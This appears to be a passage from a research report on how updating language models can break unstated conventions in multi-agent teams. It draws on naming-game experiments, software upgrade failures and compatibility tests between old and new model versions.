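The same experiments count against the third premise in some settings, because they show that groups can adapt quickly. If an update wiped out a convention, Ashery and colleagues' results suggest that agents could build a new one from empty memories in about 15 rounds. Replacing a convention can be even quicker. In one of Bin Tareaf's runs, with 24 agents running Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, six agents committed to one name faced a group that had settled on another. The whole group had adopted the minority's name after 162 meetings, or about 14 per agent. Bin Tareaf chose this run as an illustration, so it does not show how long such a change usually takes.

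After each meeting, agents in the naming game see their partner's choice and whether it matched their own. Many working agents don't get this feedback. The coding agent that looks for "bugs.txt" and finds nothing learns neither, so it has no reason to try another name. Mistakes in the naming game are also easy to recover from. If ten names are equally likely at the start, two agents match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points each per meeting, but they soon win the points back. A team that deletes the wrong file during this early period may not be able to recover it.

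A new convention may differ from the old one. The agents would coordinate as well as before, but a monitoring tool or human colleague that relied on the old name could no longer interpret what they say. Re-forming a convention is a different problem when only some agents have the update, or when agents meet only certain partners, as in the fixed networks of *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026).

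### Did the models simply know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that these groups create conventions spontaneously. They described the game to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it, and many also predicted that the players would converge on one choice. The agents might therefore be reproducing research from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the matched name after each success, which makes further matches on that name more likely.

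In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defended the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game. They pointed out that the rule treats all names alike, so it cannot explain why groups favour one of them. They also asked models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Repeating the first successful name forever works for two players, but it would prevent agreement in a larger group because different pairs would start with different names and keep them.

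The reply also cites the committed minorities as evidence that the agents are not following a script. That evidence rules out a script with a fixed outcome, but a model that had learned the theory of coordination games in training could also switch when its partners do. The Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned Q without any pressure are harder to explain as recall, because the theory gives no reason to abandon a name that has always matched.

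An update's effect on a convention depends on whether agents base their choices on what their partners do. Where a model learned to repeat what works matters little, because even a rule it picked up from research papers is in its weights, and fine-tuning can change it.

### Shared defaults and conventions

Copies of a model can also agree because they share a preference. When Ashery and colleagues let groups choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on "A", which single agents already preferred by a wide margin.

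Bin Tareaf found an extreme case of this. Groups running six of the twelve models reached agreement after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the test could register it. In the runs of the five models with complete records, both agents chose the first name in the list in all of the first twenty meetings. Two agents choosing at random from ten names would match one time in ten. The agents appeared to have agreed without negotiation. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the software entered the first name when it could not read an answer.

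Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable answers with random names. Groups running those five models still agreed, but took 75 to 129 meetings. All of these groups converged on the same name, so the models must also have shared a preference for the name itself. Groups running another model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. Some real negotiation took place once the agents could no longer rely on list order. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their results.

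Adding agents committed to a different name can distinguish a convention from a shared default, because only agents following a convention should switch once enough of their partners do. In Bin Tareaf's tests, groups running two of the models gave up their name when 20% of the agents were committed to another, and groups running five other models did so at 30% or more. Groups running two further models kept their name even at 40%. They may have had a very strong convention or only a default, and finding out which would require a larger committed share.

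If fine-tuning replaces a shared default and every agent receives the update, they will all have the new default from the first meeting. A convention stored in memory may survive the same update if the model still follows its record of past matches. But the memory may favour the old name while the retrained model is biased towards a new one. The Llama 3.1 groups that gave up Q show that a model's bias can override its memory even when every entry supports the other name.

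Another approach is to ask agents what they expect. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) argue in *Behavior is Not Enough* that the same behaviour can come from shared expectations, imitation or strategy, so researchers should measure expectations separately. They tested the idea in a public-goods game, where groups of four agents decided how much of their 10 points to contribute to a common fund. After each round, the agents privately reported which contribution they considered typical and which they considered acceptable. Agents whose contributions differed from their stated expectations tended to move their contributions towards those expectations in the next round. After an adversarial disruption, expectations recovered faster than behaviour.

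The public-goods game is a social dilemma, so its results are only indirect evidence about conventions. Asking agents what they expect others to do could still be useful, since Lewis's definition of a convention requires people to expect others to follow it. A developer could ask each agent, before and after an update, which name its next partner will choose. If an agent still expects the old name but starts using a new one, the developer should examine its preferences, because it has not misunderstood its partners. But asking may affect the result. In the public-goods game, asking agents about their expectations raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model, so a developer would also need to observe a group that nobody had questioned.

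## When old and new versions work together

An update often reaches some agents before others. Old and new versions then have to work together for hours or weeks, or indefinitely if different companies own the agents. The evidence on these mixed populations comes from arithmetic, from groups that combine different language models, and from upgrades of ordinary software. None of it comes from preference-tuned agents working with their earlier versions.

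Suppose that agents in a large group meet in random pairs and that a share $s$ of them has the update. Two old agents meet in a share $(1-s)^2$ of cases, two new agents in $s^2$, and one of each in the remaining $2s(1-s)$. If the match rates for these pairings are $M_{oo}$, $M_{nn}$ and $M_{on}$, the average match rate is

$$M(s)=(1-s)^2M_{oo}+2s(1-s)M_{on}+s^2M_{nn}.$$

In the worked example of fine-tuning, coding agents that had to pick the same file name matched at a rate of 0.82 when both were old, 0.35 when one was old and one was new, and 0.57 when both were new. At these rates, the group's average falls to about 0.50 when roughly two thirds of the agents have the update, which is lower than either before the rollout or after it.

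The low point comes partway through whenever mixed pairs match less often than both old pairs and new pairs. Setting the slope of $M(s)$ to zero gives its position:

$$s^*=\frac{M_{oo}-M_{on}}{M_{oo}+M_{nn}-2M_{on}}=\frac{0.47}{0.69}\approx 0.68.$$

If the match rate of mixed pairs lies between the other two, the average moves in only one direction, so it is lowest at the start or the finish. If it is higher than both, the average peaks partway through. The table applies the formula to the three settings from the file example.

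| Setting | No agents updated | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | All updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=0.5$, reward gap 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| $\beta=0.1$, reward gap 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| $\beta=0.1$, reward gap 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

In the top row, the updated agents still prefer the old name, so the average only drifts down. In the bottom row, the group ends up better than it began, but its agents match only half the time partway through. With two names, the average is lowest, at one half, when the group as a whole picks each name equally often.

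The average payoff falls further in the lamp game. If an update reverses the code in both roles, matched pairs earn 10 and mixed pairs lose 10, so the average is $10(1-2s)^2$, where $s$ is the share of agents with the update. The average reaches zero when half the agents have the update. Removing the wall always earns 5, so the group would do better to do that than use the lamp when between 15% and 85% of its members use the new code.

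Small teams can do worse than the formula suggests, because an agent never meets itself. In a team of two with one agent updated, every meeting is mixed, between an old version and a new one, and the match rate is 0.35. In a team of three with two agents updated, two of the three pairs are mixed, and the average match rate is 0.42.

### Updated agents and committed minorities

The formula treats each agent's habits as fixed. Agents that remember past meetings may change their habits, so the updated agents could bring the others to the new convention or return to the old one themselves. The experiments on critical mass may not predict which will happen, because they used committed agents, whereas updated agents may share a new default but still respond to what their partners do.

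They may also follow the new default only some of the time, as in the file example, where the updated agent picks the new name in 69% of cases. A published critical mass of 21% is therefore more likely to be a lower bound for a rollout than the exact point at which the group flips, since committed agents promote their choice in every meeting and can't be persuaded to switch. Comparing updated agents to a committed minority also becomes less accurate as the rollout continues, because the developer keeps turning old agents into new ones, whereas a committed minority stays the same size. Flint and colleagues add that a committed group can sometimes move a population to a distant convention through an intermediate one.

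A closer experiment is the naming game in *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Its 24 agents differed only in which model they ran, with eight each running a large, a medium and a small model of the same family. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled its memory with a meaningless five-letter label assigned to its model, so the group began in complete disagreement. In each meeting between two agents, one said a label and the other added it to its memory. The prompt offered no reward and did not ask the agents to agree.

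In all seven families tested, groups most often settled on the label of the strongest model. They settled on the largest Gemma 4 model's label in 78% of its 108 trials, compared with the third expected by chance. When two models had 12 agents each, groups settled on Claude Opus 5's label over Claude Haiku 4.5's in 81% of trials, and on GPT-5's over GPT-5 mini's in 67%. The Gemini family is closest to a mix of old and new versions, because its three models were successive generations of Gemini Flash. Groups settled on the newest model's label most often and the oldest model's least often.

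Minegishi and colleagues explain the result by how strongly each model favours the majority label in its memory. If a label fills a share $m$ of an agent's memory and one other label fills the rest, the agent says the first label with probability

$$m+w\,m(1-m)(2m-1),$$

where $w$ is the model's "assertion strength". With $w=0$, an agent whose memory is 60% one label says that label 60% of the time. The smallest Gemma model has a $w$ of 2.52, which raises this to 72%, and the largest has 3.44, which raises it to 77%. The larger model keeps using its own label while it hears others, and the smaller models drift towards it.

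Their equation for the whole group also suggests a critical mass for agents that still respond to their partners. With two labels, let $x$ be the share of messages that use the new one, and let $w_n$ and $w_o$ be the strengths of the models that started with the new and old labels. The equation reduces to

$$\frac{dx}{d\tau}=x(1-x)\big[w_n x-w_o(1-x)\big],$$

where $\tau$ is time. The new label gains ground once its share exceeds $w_o/(w_o+w_n)$. If the largest Gemma model brought the new label and the smallest had the old one, the threshold would be 42%. In the reverse case it would be 58%.

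These thresholds are extrapolations, because every population in the experiment started with equal numbers of each model. The equation also assigns each label the strength of the model that first used it, even after other models adopt it, and it fits poorly in trials that the smallest model won. If an update leaves a model's strength unchanged, the threshold would be one half. This may be the usual case for fine-tuning, which does not change a model's size. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the models won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, too close to identify a leader.

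The updated agents' memories could matter more than their strength. In the experiment, each model started with a memory full of its own label. If an updated agent instead inherited notes that record the old convention, following the majority of its memory more closely would lead it to preserve that convention.

A group can also stay split. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* includes ten-agent groups in which two agents ran a Yi model and the other eight ran Qwen or TinyLlama models. In one such mix, the two Yi agents settled on the label "vel" and the other eight on "sol". The same split appeared in all three runs under random pairing, and again under two other rules for pairing agents. Yi agents could agree among themselves, so the split was not due to a general inability to coordinate. In a group split eight to two, random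 pairs would match only 64% of the time. The agents remembered just three past messages, which may have made it harder for the minority to notice which label most of the group used.

### Mixed teams with a job to do

Naming games isolate conventions, but a team's work also depends on how capable its members are. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested six mixed teams, each with a warrior, a forager and a miner running different models. It compared each team's scores with the average scores of the same three models when each played only with copies of itself. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. Their scores on tasks that did not need coordination rose by 1.1 points, so the total fell by only 0.8 points. A developer who looked only at the total could easily miss the loss of coordination. Changing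 which model played which role also changed the results.

Losses can be much larger when a team must divide a task without talking. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) used a game in which each player privately picks a number and the group's numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each of up to 15 rounds, every player sees the same feedback about the total. When the feedback gave the exact size of the error, mixed groups of two or three agents solved 14% of games, while single-model groups given the same kind of prompt solved 41% to 71%. The mixed groups' failed games ended only about 1.5 from the target on average.

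The loss disappeared when the feedback was only "too low" or "too high". Mixed groups then solved 80% of games, within the range of 68% to 93% for single-model groups. One possible reason is that exact feedback requires players to divide the correction between them. If the total is 10 too low, two players succeed if each adds 5 but overshoot if each adds 10. Models that divide corrections differently could keep missing, although Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation. The agents received feedback after every round and still failed, so feedback alone does not guarantee that partners will adapt in time.

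The same work includes a fine-tuning experiment, though no group in it mixed versions. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model to repeat its previous guess, rewarding it when another model judged its reasons for doing so sound. The original model almost never repeated a guess, and the last checkpoint almost always did. Groups running intermediate checkpoints often solved more games than groups running the original model or the last checkpoint. A mix of old agents that adjust and new agents that repeat their guesses might therefore do better than a group of either kind alone. In human groups, some players similarly keep one number for a whole game while others adjust.

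In *Theory of Scene* (2026), pairing an agent with a different model sometimes helped. Agents that try to predict a partner running the same model may predict their own next move and then get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who both step to the same side. All the baseline methods succeeded more often when the second agent ran a Gemma model instead of the same Qwen model. A weaker Qwen model was also different enough to break the symmetry, but it brought no significant gain. Mixing versions can therefore help a team whose members are too alike, if the new partner is capable.

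### Where the updated agents sit

In many teams, one coordinator talks to everyone and most workers talk only to the coordinator, so random pairing describes these teams poorly. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* measures how position affects a convention in simulated networks of 10,000 agents, whose choices follow probabilities recorded from four language models. On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 3% when committed agents took the best-connected positions, 16% when they took random ones and 35% when they took the least-connected ones.

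Those figures are for committed agents, but position matters even for agents that never influence one another, because well-connected agents take part in more meetings. On a network with otherwise random links, $s$ in the formula becomes the updated agents' share of all connections. In the uneven network, the best-connected 2.5% of agents have about 16% of the connections. With the match rates from the file example, updating only these agents would lower the average from 0.82 to 0.69, while updating the same number of randomly chosen agents would lower it only to 0.80.

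The length of a rollout may matter too. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated agents that copy the majority of their neighbours, with committed agents moving among them. In many configurations, even a committed minority that made little progress at first eventually converted everyone. These agents follow a fixed rule and do not run language models, so the result is only a reason to be careful about leaving a small updated group in place for months.

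### Upgrades in ordinary software

Engineers have better records of version mismatches in distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. These systems often get rolling upgrades, in which engineers replace the software on a few machines at a time while the rest keep working. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studied 123 upgrade failures in eight widely used systems. About two thirds occurred because two versions made incompatible assumptions about the same data. The data was in storage in 60% of these incompatibilities and in messages between machines in 40%.

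Most of the incompatibilities concerned the format of the data, but about a third concerned its meaning. In one case, a program running an old version of Kafka, a system for passing data between applications, left a time setting at "default". The newer server read the message correctly but treated "default" as meaning that no expiry time was needed. Code written on the old assumption that there would be an expiry time then tried to use it, and the system failed. As when Bob misread the lamp, the signal was received correctly but had a different meaning for each side.

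In 18 cases, the symptoms appeared only while old and new versions were running together, and service could return to normal once the upgrade finished. Zhang and colleagues still class all of these as catastrophic, because they affected all or most users. One update to Cassandra, a database, changed the identifiers that machines exchange in routine messages. Messages from upgraded machines started a process that the old machines could not complete, and the whole cluster stopped working. The formula's trough has the same pattern, in which the system works at both ends and fails in the middle.

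Zhang and colleagues searched for reports that mentioned upgrades, so their study does not show that upgrades usually fail. In an earlier random sample, only 7 of 198 failures involved an upgrade. The upgrade failures that Zhang and colleagues studied were hard to catch in advance, and 63% reached released software. Five years later, *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) still found upgrade bugs in storage systems, including six that crashed the whole cluster.

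Tacit conventions may be harder to monitor than data formats because a misread signal between language-model agents often raises no error. By contrast, 70% of the cases that Zhang and colleagues studied had easily visible symptoms, such as a crash or a fatal error.

Knight Capital's trading system failure shows how much damage one old component can do. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers that sent its share orders to market. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code in place. In 2005, Knight moved the part that counted completed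 shares without testing whether Power Peg would still stop when it should.

On August 1, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders for shares Knight had already bought or sold. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", but they did not act on them.

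During the incident, Knight removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. All eight servers then read the flag the old way, but incoming orders still used it the new way. Restoring an old version therefore helps only if the messages it receives also follow the old convention. The same failure could happen in a team of agents if a developer restored one agent's old checkpoint while its partners, or the notes in its memory, kept using the new signals.

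The comparison has limits. Knight's flag was defined in code, and a missing safety check let one misread signal generate millions of orders. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident, but no such check exists for an unwritten convention.

The research literature seems to contain no comparable account of a working team of language-model agents breaking down after a model update. News reports and companies' incident records may hold cases that researchers have not described. The lack of published accounts is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, since companies seldom have to publish them and may not trace a gradual loss of coordination to an update. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that a new model version can fundamentally change how a multi-agent system behaves, and advises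 developers to retest any agent that receives one. It presents this as a risk, not as a lesson from a particular incident.

*TeamTR* (2026) gives a small laboratory example, in which researchers replaced one member of a team running Qwen2.5 with the newer Qwen3. The two generations could differ in their default system prompts and in whether they marked their reasoning with special tags. Since team members read one another's output, these differences changed what every agent saw. The researchers gave all the agents the same system prompt and turned the reasoning tags off. Their method guarantees certain properties of later training updates, but the guarantee does not cover the replacement itself.

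### Choosing the order of an update

Replacing every agent at once avoids mixed pairs. In the file example, the match rate would fall from 0.82 to 0.57 without first dropping to 0.50. Past software failures suggest that this removes only part of the risk. Of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied, 43% could occur only during a rolling upgrade. The other 57% could also occur when everything changed at once, mostly because the new version could not handle data that the old one had stored. Agents that inherit notes face the same problem. Replacing everything at once also exposes all the work to any fault in the new version, and it is impossible if other companies own some of the agents.

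Updating in stages limits the damage from faults in a single agent but creates mixed pairs. If the updated share rises steadily from zero to one, each of the three weights in the formula averages one third, so the average match rate over the rollout is simply

$$\frac{M_{oo}+M_{on}+M_{nn}}{3}.$$

In the file example this is 0.58. With the larger reward gap it is 0.62, although the group scores above 0.8 at both ends. A long pause near the middle lowers the score the most, and a brief first stage lowers it only a little.

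A small first stage can also hide the problem. With 10% of agents updated, the group's average is still 0.73, but the updated agents match only 37% of the time. If agents learn from their partners, the results may be even more misleading, because a few updated agents surrounded by old ones may follow the old convention and show their new default only when a later stage brings enough of them together.

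Keeping versions apart means assigning tasks so that old agents work only with old agents and new agents only with new ones. The average is then $(1-s)M_{oo}+sM_{nn}$, which is 0.65 when two thirds of the agents have the update, compared with 0.50 under random pairing. The developer has to run two systems for a while and prevent them from sharing notes or files. Putting a version number on every message and stored note helps enforce the separation. Cassandra's developers added the version number to the message itself because their existing version check could fail when a message sometimes arrived before the sender's version was known.

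Updating agents by role can be worse than updating them at random. If one group of agents always writes files for another group to read, updating all the readers first means that every exchange pairs an old version with a new one, and the match rate is 0.35. The same problem occurs in a team with a single coordinator if the developer updates the coordinator first. If the developer starts with the workers instead, the average match rate declines gradually, and updating the coordinator once two thirds of the workers have been updated keeps it from falling below about 0.50.

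A developer who controls all the agents can avoid most of these losses by updating one whole team at a time, along with its notes. Any fault in the new version then affects only a few teams at first, and no old agent has to interpret a new one. Updating by team does not help if the new agents coordinate poorly among themselves, but a self-play score would show that. Where teams cannot be separated, the developer needs to know the match rate of mixed pairs before the rollout. If it is close to the rates for old pairs and new pairs, a gradual rollout is reasonable. If it is much lower, the developer should either keep the period when both versions are running short or postpone the update until the two versions can coordinate.

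## Detecting failures that single-agent tests miss

The fourth premise is that developers' usual tests do not detect when an update has broken a convention. The result would be a silent coordination failure, in which agents perform worse together but no error is raised and single-agent tests miss the decline. No published study appears to have looked for such failures after preference fine-tuning, so the evidence comes from updated classifiers, new language model releases, and games between separately built agents.

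### When a better agent makes a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gave an early account of how an update can improve an AI system but harm its teamwork with a person who has learned when to trust it. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), describes a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

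Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients, follows the advice on elderly patients, and checks the advice on everyone else without error. If the old version's 50 mistakes all concern younger patients, she catches every one. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but if they all concern elderly patients, she acts on all of them.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with paid workers who labelled 150 objects as defective or not. A simulated assistant called Marvin recommended a label for each. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also get the correct label without Marvin, but earned nothing for it. Marvin erred on certain kinds of object, such as blue squares, and workers had to learn which. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% for some workers. They did better if the update introduced no new kinds of mistake. If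 it introduced some, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had not changed, because they had to relearn when to trust it.

The same thing can happen when the partner is another program. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that improving one machine-learning model can worsen the models that use its output, even after developers retrain those models. One example was a system that detects cars and pedestrians. A team may therefore not recover even when partners have a chance to adapt.

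Neither case involves a convention. Between the doctor and her software, only the doctor adapts, and the new advice about elderly patients is wrong. A detailed enough test of the software alone would find the new mistakes.

### Counting the answers that got worse

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all test cases that are negative flips. The invented example below compares two updates to a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly.

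| | Right before and after | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong before and after | New accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update 1 | 78 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 82% | 2% |
| Update 2 | 70 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 86% | 10% |

Update 2 gives the more accurate model but turns five times as many correct answers into wrong ones. Yan and colleagues found that retraining causes flips even when accuracy doesn't improve. Two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights were both 78.3% accurate, yet disagreed on 10.4% of images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one classifier with the other gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%.

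Some researchers divide by the number of answers that used to be right, which gives a larger figure, 12.5% for Update 2. Sheng and Lu (2026) used this version in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* to compare successive releases of language models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Qwen3 scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5 but got wrong 29.3% of the questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the figure was only 2.6%.

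Reverting to the old model also causes flips. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the old model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the new model's. If partner agents have already adapted to an update, undoing it may disrupt them more than the update did.

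Average accuracy hides all of these changes, and Sheng and Lu write that developers use almost no other measure to judge a release. Bansal and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2019. Neither group surveyed developers, but if both groups are right, the usual tests would miss even ordinary new errors.

A developer who does track negative flips can still miss a broken convention. In the file example, "bugs.txt" and "issues.txt" are both correct names, so switching from one to the other is not a flip. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a question has several right answers, the measure counts a change from one to another as neither a positive nor a negative flip. Counting every case in which the two versions answer differently would catch the new file name, but it would also catch every harmless change of wording and would not show which changes matter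 to a partner.

### Pairing the old version with the new

A developer has to test partners together to find out whether they can work together, because solo scores are a poor guide to teamwork even without an update. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. Together, each copy saw only part of the maze, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all the models did worse with a copy than alone, even when the solo task used the same divided maps. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

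*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested eight models, each in groups of ten copies, and found that general ability did not predict cooperation. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini completed 50% as many tasks as perfect play would allow, while groups of the more capable o3 completed only 17%.

A direct test of an update uses four pairings: old with old, new with new, and one of each with the roles assigned both ways. Let $J_{on}$ be the score with the old version in the first role and the new one in the second, and define the other three scores in the same way. The gap is

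$$G=\min(J_{oo},J_{nn})-\frac{J_{on}+J_{no}}{2}.$$

A positive gap means that mixed pairs do worse, on average, than either version paired with its own copies. In the file example's main setting, the gap is $0.57-0.35=0.22$. The table also shows the test's results for the report's other invented updates.

| Update | Old with old | Mixed pairs | New with new | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File names, $\beta=0.5$, reward gap 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | −0.05 |
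| File names, $\beta=0.1$, reward gap 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| File names, $\beta=0.1$, reward gap 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Lamp code reversed in both roles | 10 | −10 | 10 | 20 |
| Lamp code reversed only when guessing | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

The comparison uses the lower same-version score because an update may simply make an agent stronger or weaker, in which case a mixed pair would usually score between the two same-version pairs. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) found early signs of this pattern in Hanabi. Teams of Grok 3 Mini agents averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini agents averaged 11.3. Teams that combined them scored in between, so the test would show no gap.

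Swapping roles prevents a different false alarm. Suppose the old version contributes 5 points in either role, while the new one contributes 8 when it sends signals and 2 when it reads them. Both same-version pairs score 10. An old sender with a new reader scores only 7, which suggests incompatibility, but a new sender with an old reader scores 13, so the mixed average is also 10 and the gap is zero. Whenever each agent adds a fixed amount in each role, the mixed average equals the average of the two same-version scores, so it cannot fall below the lower one. The mixed average also cannot fall below the lower score if the contributions multiply, as when a job succeeds only if both agents independently do their part. A positive gap too large to be chance therefore suggests that the two versions are incompatible.

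Real pairs of models show both effects. Davidson and colleagues scored joint maze-solving on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. GPT-4.1 mini paired with the stronger o3 scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each did better with a copy of themselves than with each other, which produces a positive gap.

The gap should not replace the four scores used to calculate it. In the last row of the table, the gap is negative even though the update has ruined the code even between new copies. The gap is also negative in the first row, although replacing one old agent lowers the pair's match rate by 5 points. In the main setting, the same replacement lowers the match rate by 47 points, while the gap is 22. A developer planning a staged release needs to know this loss as well as the gap.

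### The cost of the test

Small losses take many trials to detect. To compare success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation gives the number of interactions needed in each pairing as

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a real change of this size four times in five. For the fall from 82% to 77% in the table's first row, $n$ is about 1,020 per pairing, or about 4,000 interactions across the four pairings. Distinguishing 57% from 35% takes only about 80 interactions per pairing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates this kind of calculation.

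The formula assumes that the interactions are independent. Running 50 tasks 20 times each gives 1,000 results, but they carry less information than results from 1,000 different tasks, and *evalci* includes a correction for this. Repeating tasks can still help when a model's answers vary from run to run. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), sampling each question ten times instead of once reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. A developer who tests many conventions needs a stricter significance threshold for each, since 20 tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average when nothing is wrong.

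Checking the step where agents coordinate can require fewer test cases than judging the finished job. *AgentEval* (2026) scored each step of an agent's work separately and found that tests of the final result needed four times as many cases to detect a decline equally well. For the coding agents, this would mean comparing the file names instead of checking whether the bugs disappear.

### Predicting which cases will get worse

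Predicting an update's failures from how the model behaves on each case would take even fewer resources. Sheng and Lu tried this on six benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. They studied six updates to open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Five were between models of similar ability, and the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, was a much larger jump. Each update was a whole release, so the results do not isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning.

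Some of the warning signals Sheng and Lu tested need only one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two versions, such as the KL divergence between their outputs or the change in the probability of a given answer. For each update, Sheng and Lu fitted a simple statistical model that predicted negative flips from the new model's confidence. They then added one other signal at a time and checked whether predictions improved on held-out cases.

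No single signal worked best in every case. The new model's confidence was the strongest predictor on multiple-choice questions and was usually enough for the simpler mathematics. Comparisons of likelihood and KL divergence helped most often with harder mathematics and programming, but how much they helped varied between updates. Combining several comparisons rarely beat the best single one.

Lost answers were also much easier to predict when the researchers knew which answers used to be right. Among those answers on MMLU-Pro, a confidence-based ranking rated a lost answer riskier than a kept one 82% to 85% of the time. When the researchers included all the questions, as a developer without an answer key would have to, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

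These signals are even less suited to detecting broken conventions, because Sheng and Lu judged them by how well they predict wrong answers. An agent may write "issues.txt" with complete confidence. Comparing the two versions would show the new name but not whether a partner still looks for the old one. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model, which brought a clear net gain in only one of three cases. In a team of agents, that remedy would itself mix old and new versions.

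### Finding where a team relies on unstated meaning

The four-pairing test works best when the developer knows where to look. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) presents a method for detecting communication beyond the literal content of messages. It uses Hanabi, where one can calculate exactly what a player could know from the hints and visible cards alone.

For each card a player puts down, the method calculates the probability that the play would fail if the hints had only their literal meaning. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It is separate from the gap between pairings.

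In one of the paper's examples, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Excluding the cards the player can see, eight possible cards remain, counting duplicates: one red 2, two blue 4s, and five that would fail. The literal failure probability is 5/8. If players often play such cards and seldom fail, they must be getting information from somewhere else, such as their partner's choice of hint.

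Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices, apart from their literal content, reveal nothing about the hidden cards. The table gives some of their results, with gaps in percentage points.

| Players | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap |
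|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People playing with an AI partner | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Pairs of rule-based AI agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

Off-belief learning trains agents in levels. Agents at the first level read earlier moves almost entirely for their literal content, and agents at each higher level interpret the moves of the level below. The gap between how risky plays looked and how often they failed grew at every level. Level 5 agents made plays that looked three times as risky as those of level 1 agents, but failed less often.

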